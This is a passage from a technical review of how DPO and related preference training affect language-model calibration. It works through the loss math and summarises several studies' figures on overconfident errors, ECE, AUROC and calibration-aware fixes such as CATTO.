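The DPO loss constrains the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, but not the probabilities themselves. On a four-option question where A is the chosen answer and B the rejected one, a policy that gives A 90% and B 3% has the same loss as one that gives A 3% and B 0.1%. The loss therefore does not favour the better-calibrated policy.

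The setting of β adds a second distortion. Suppose there are only two options, the reference model gives each 50%, and 60% of the labels favour A. At DPO's optimum, the implicit reward correctly predicts 60%. But with β at 0.1, the policy's odds for A are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so it gives A 98%. The policy would give A 60% only if β were 1. The same applies to RLHF with an accurate reward model.

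Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured how confident released models are when they are wrong. They compared five base models, which had only learned to predict text, with their instruction-tuned versions on about 22,000 factual questions. Each base model gave a probability of at least 95% (averaged over tokens) to between 38 and 104 wrong answers, and each tuned version to between 560 and 2,061. The tuned models also gave more correct answers at that level, but the share of answers at that level that were wrong rose from 3–4% to 11–26%. For a calibrated model, that share would be at most 5%.

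Part of the increase came from the chat format used to question the tuned models. Given the same plain prompts as the base models, three tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors. Instruction tuning includes supervised training as well as preference training, so these ratios do not measure the effect of DPO alone. In a run that gives more specific evidence, Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with DPO for several passes through the data. Limiting the margin reduced confident errors by up to 35% compared with ordinary DPO, which suggests that unbounded margins contributed to these errors.

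### Supervised training, reinforcement learning and DPO compared

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared the three methods by training the same starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on data from the same seven tasks. Four tasks had fixed answer labels, and confidence was the chosen label's share of the probability given to all labels. The other three were mathematics problems, trivia questions with supporting documents, and trivia questions without them. For these, the model judged its own answer, and confidence was the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". AUROC here is the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one.

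| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised training produced by far the best calibration. Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence, yet both methods ended with a lower ECE than the starting model. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, since confidence remained extreme. On yes/no questions about a passage, they sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence. In the second-lowest group, the DPO model was right 76% of the time but gave its answers a probability of almost 100%. The supervised model was right 75.2% of the time in its second-lowest group, with an average confidence of 75.5%.

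The drop in DPO's average AUROC comes almost entirely from the mathematics problems, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. The average over the other six tasks did not change.

For mathematics and trivia, the rejected response in each answer pair was an empty string. Such pairs train the policy to write something rather than nothing, but not to prefer a correct answer to a wrong one. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how DPO would affect confidence on these tasks if the rejected responses were realistic wrong answers. The empty strings cannot explain all the results, because the pairs for the "Yes" or "No" judgments did contrast right and wrong labels, and the AUROC rose on trivia without documents. The starting model had also already been through reinforcement learning, so the comparison shows how well each method corrects an overconfident model, not how much it would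 worsen the calibration of a well-calibrated one.

### Adding a calibration term to DPO

Parikh, Panchal and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, tried to constrain the probabilities during DPO itself. They add a calibration loss for both responses to the usual DPO loss. For each token it is

z · (1 − c) + (1 − z) · c

where c is the probability of the policy's most likely token and z estimates the chance that this token is correct. The method calculates z as the logistic function of the correct token's probability minus that of its strongest competitor. For tokens in the rejected response, 1 − z replaces z.

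Calibrated confidence does not minimise this loss. If z is fixed at 0.7, the loss is 0.42 at a confidence of 0.7 but 0.30 at a confidence of 1. In the chosen response, the loss in practice raises confidence when the most likely token is right and lowers it when that token is wrong, which can still reduce overconfident errors.

Parikh and colleagues tested the method on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using questions with fixed answer choices. The figures below are averages over five datasets. The models in the last two columns were trained on a different dataset, the general-knowledge test MMLU.

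| Method | ECE, same dataset | Accuracy, same dataset | ECE, trained on MMLU | Accuracy, trained on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.1% | 68.2% | 25.8% | 28.0% |
| DPO | 25.0% | 70.0% | 27.9% | 32.1% |
| DPO with CATTO | 21.2% | 70.5% | 22.2% | 32.4% |

DPO did not change the average ECE when training and test data came from the same dataset. On unfamiliar datasets, it improved accuracy but worsened calibration. CATTO had a lower ECE than DPO on every dataset in both settings, but an ECE above 20% is still very high. The models were also not far above guessing on some of the unfamiliar datasets. On two with three possible answers, the DPO policy was right 37% and 39% of the time.

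A second test shows more clearly whether a policy's confidence can identify its correct answers. The policy sampled eight answers to each question, and Parikh and colleagues kept the one with the highest confidence. With ordinary DPO, the average accuracy was 66.5%, lower than the 70.0% from a single answer generated without random sampling. With CATTO, it was 76.2%, compared with 70.5% for a single answer. The two policies' single answers were about equally accurate, so the difference suggests that CATTO's confidence was better at identifying correct answers. CATTO has not yet been extended to open-ended text, where the correctness of a token is harder to define.

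### Fewer wrong answers flagged

Another way to test a policy's confidence is to have it check its own work. In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B solve school mathematics problems and then mark each of its answers pass or fail. They used DPO to train one version on correct and incorrect solutions, and another on correct and incorrect verdicts. The following counts correspond to the percentages they reported.

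| Model | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 40 of 59 (67.8%) | 39 of 291 (13.4%) | 51% |
| DPO on solutions | 21 of 47 (44.7%) | 31 of 303 (10.2%) | 40% |
| DPO on verdicts | 19 of 41 (46.3%) | 9 of 209 (4.3%) | 68% |

Both versions flagged a smaller share of their errors after DPO. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were so few wrong answers. For training on solutions, a rough 95% interval is 5 to 42 percentage points. The model trained on solutions also made fewer errors, and those that remained may have been harder to spot.

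The two versions seem to have changed differently. After training on verdicts, the model raised far fewer false alarms, and a larger share of its flags were right. It became more reluctant to fail an answer, but not clearly worse at telling right from wrong. After training on solutions, the model missed more errors, and a smaller share of its flags were right. Nikazad and Ramanujan suggest that training on preferred solutions may have raised the model's confidence generally, but they did not test this.

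### When DPO improves calibration

Other experiments have used DPO to make models better calibrated, which suggests that preference training doesn't always cause overconfidence. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B on pairs of wrong answers in which one was closer to the truth. For example, if the shortest route through a network has length 5, an answer of 8 is less wrong than 11. GPT-4o judged which answer in each pair was less wrong.

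With the best method of choosing pairs, the average ECE of the answer probabilities over four tasks fell from 0.378 to 0.284. Across all methods, ECE fell in 23 of 32 comparisons and rose in the other nine. Yao and colleagues also tried ordinary pairs of right and wrong answers on three of the tasks.

| Training pairs, from the model's own answers | Average ECE | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.312 | 45.5% |
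| Right over wrong | 0.253 | 55.0% |
| Less wrong over more wrong | 0.213 | 49.9% |
| Half of each | 0.205 | 53.0% |

Training on pairs of wrong answers improved calibration more than training on pairs that ranked a right answer above a wrong one, though the latter improved accuracy most. Yao and colleagues suggest that comparing wrong answers teaches finer distinctions. Their data give this explanation little support, because more accurate judgments of which answer was less wrong did not lead to better calibration. The test sets were also small, with about 60 questions or fewer per task.

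Preference pairs can also train a model's stated confidence directly. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a model to list the factual claims in its answer with a confidence level for each. They checked the claims against retrieved evidence and had another language model correct the confidence levels and the reasoning behind them. They used the corrected version as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. Both versions made the same claims, so DPO had to learn from the differences in confidence. DPO doesn't constrain absolute probabilities, but this matters less here because the right confidence level is written in the text.

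On biographies, this stage of training lowered the ECE of stated confidence from 0.438 to 0.195 and raised the AUROC from 0.618 to 0.688. On a second benchmark, the AUROC rose from 0.605 to 0.648, but the ECE did not improve.

Leng and colleagues also adapted their correction to DPO by adding the two PPO-M terms to its loss, with implicit rewards in place of scores. When they applied this loss to a Mistral-7B policy already trained with DPO, the average ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.33 to 0.18 when the model reasoned before answering. Further training with ordinary DPO on the chosen and rejected responses in the same new dataset lowered it to 0.24, so more than half of the improvement came from training on the new pairs, without a change to the loss.

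Most of the harm to stated confidence seems to come from the pairs and rewards that developers choose. The strongest evidence is the comparison between PPO-M and its control, which differed only in the reward model. The objective itself causes part of the harm to answer probabilities. With a low β, the optimal policy turns a 60% preference into near certainty even if annotators label every pair honestly, so better pairs alone cannot calibrate those probabilities. Xie and colleagues recommend a short round of supervised training after reinforcement learning, using correct answers sampled from the model itself to preserve its way of reasoning.
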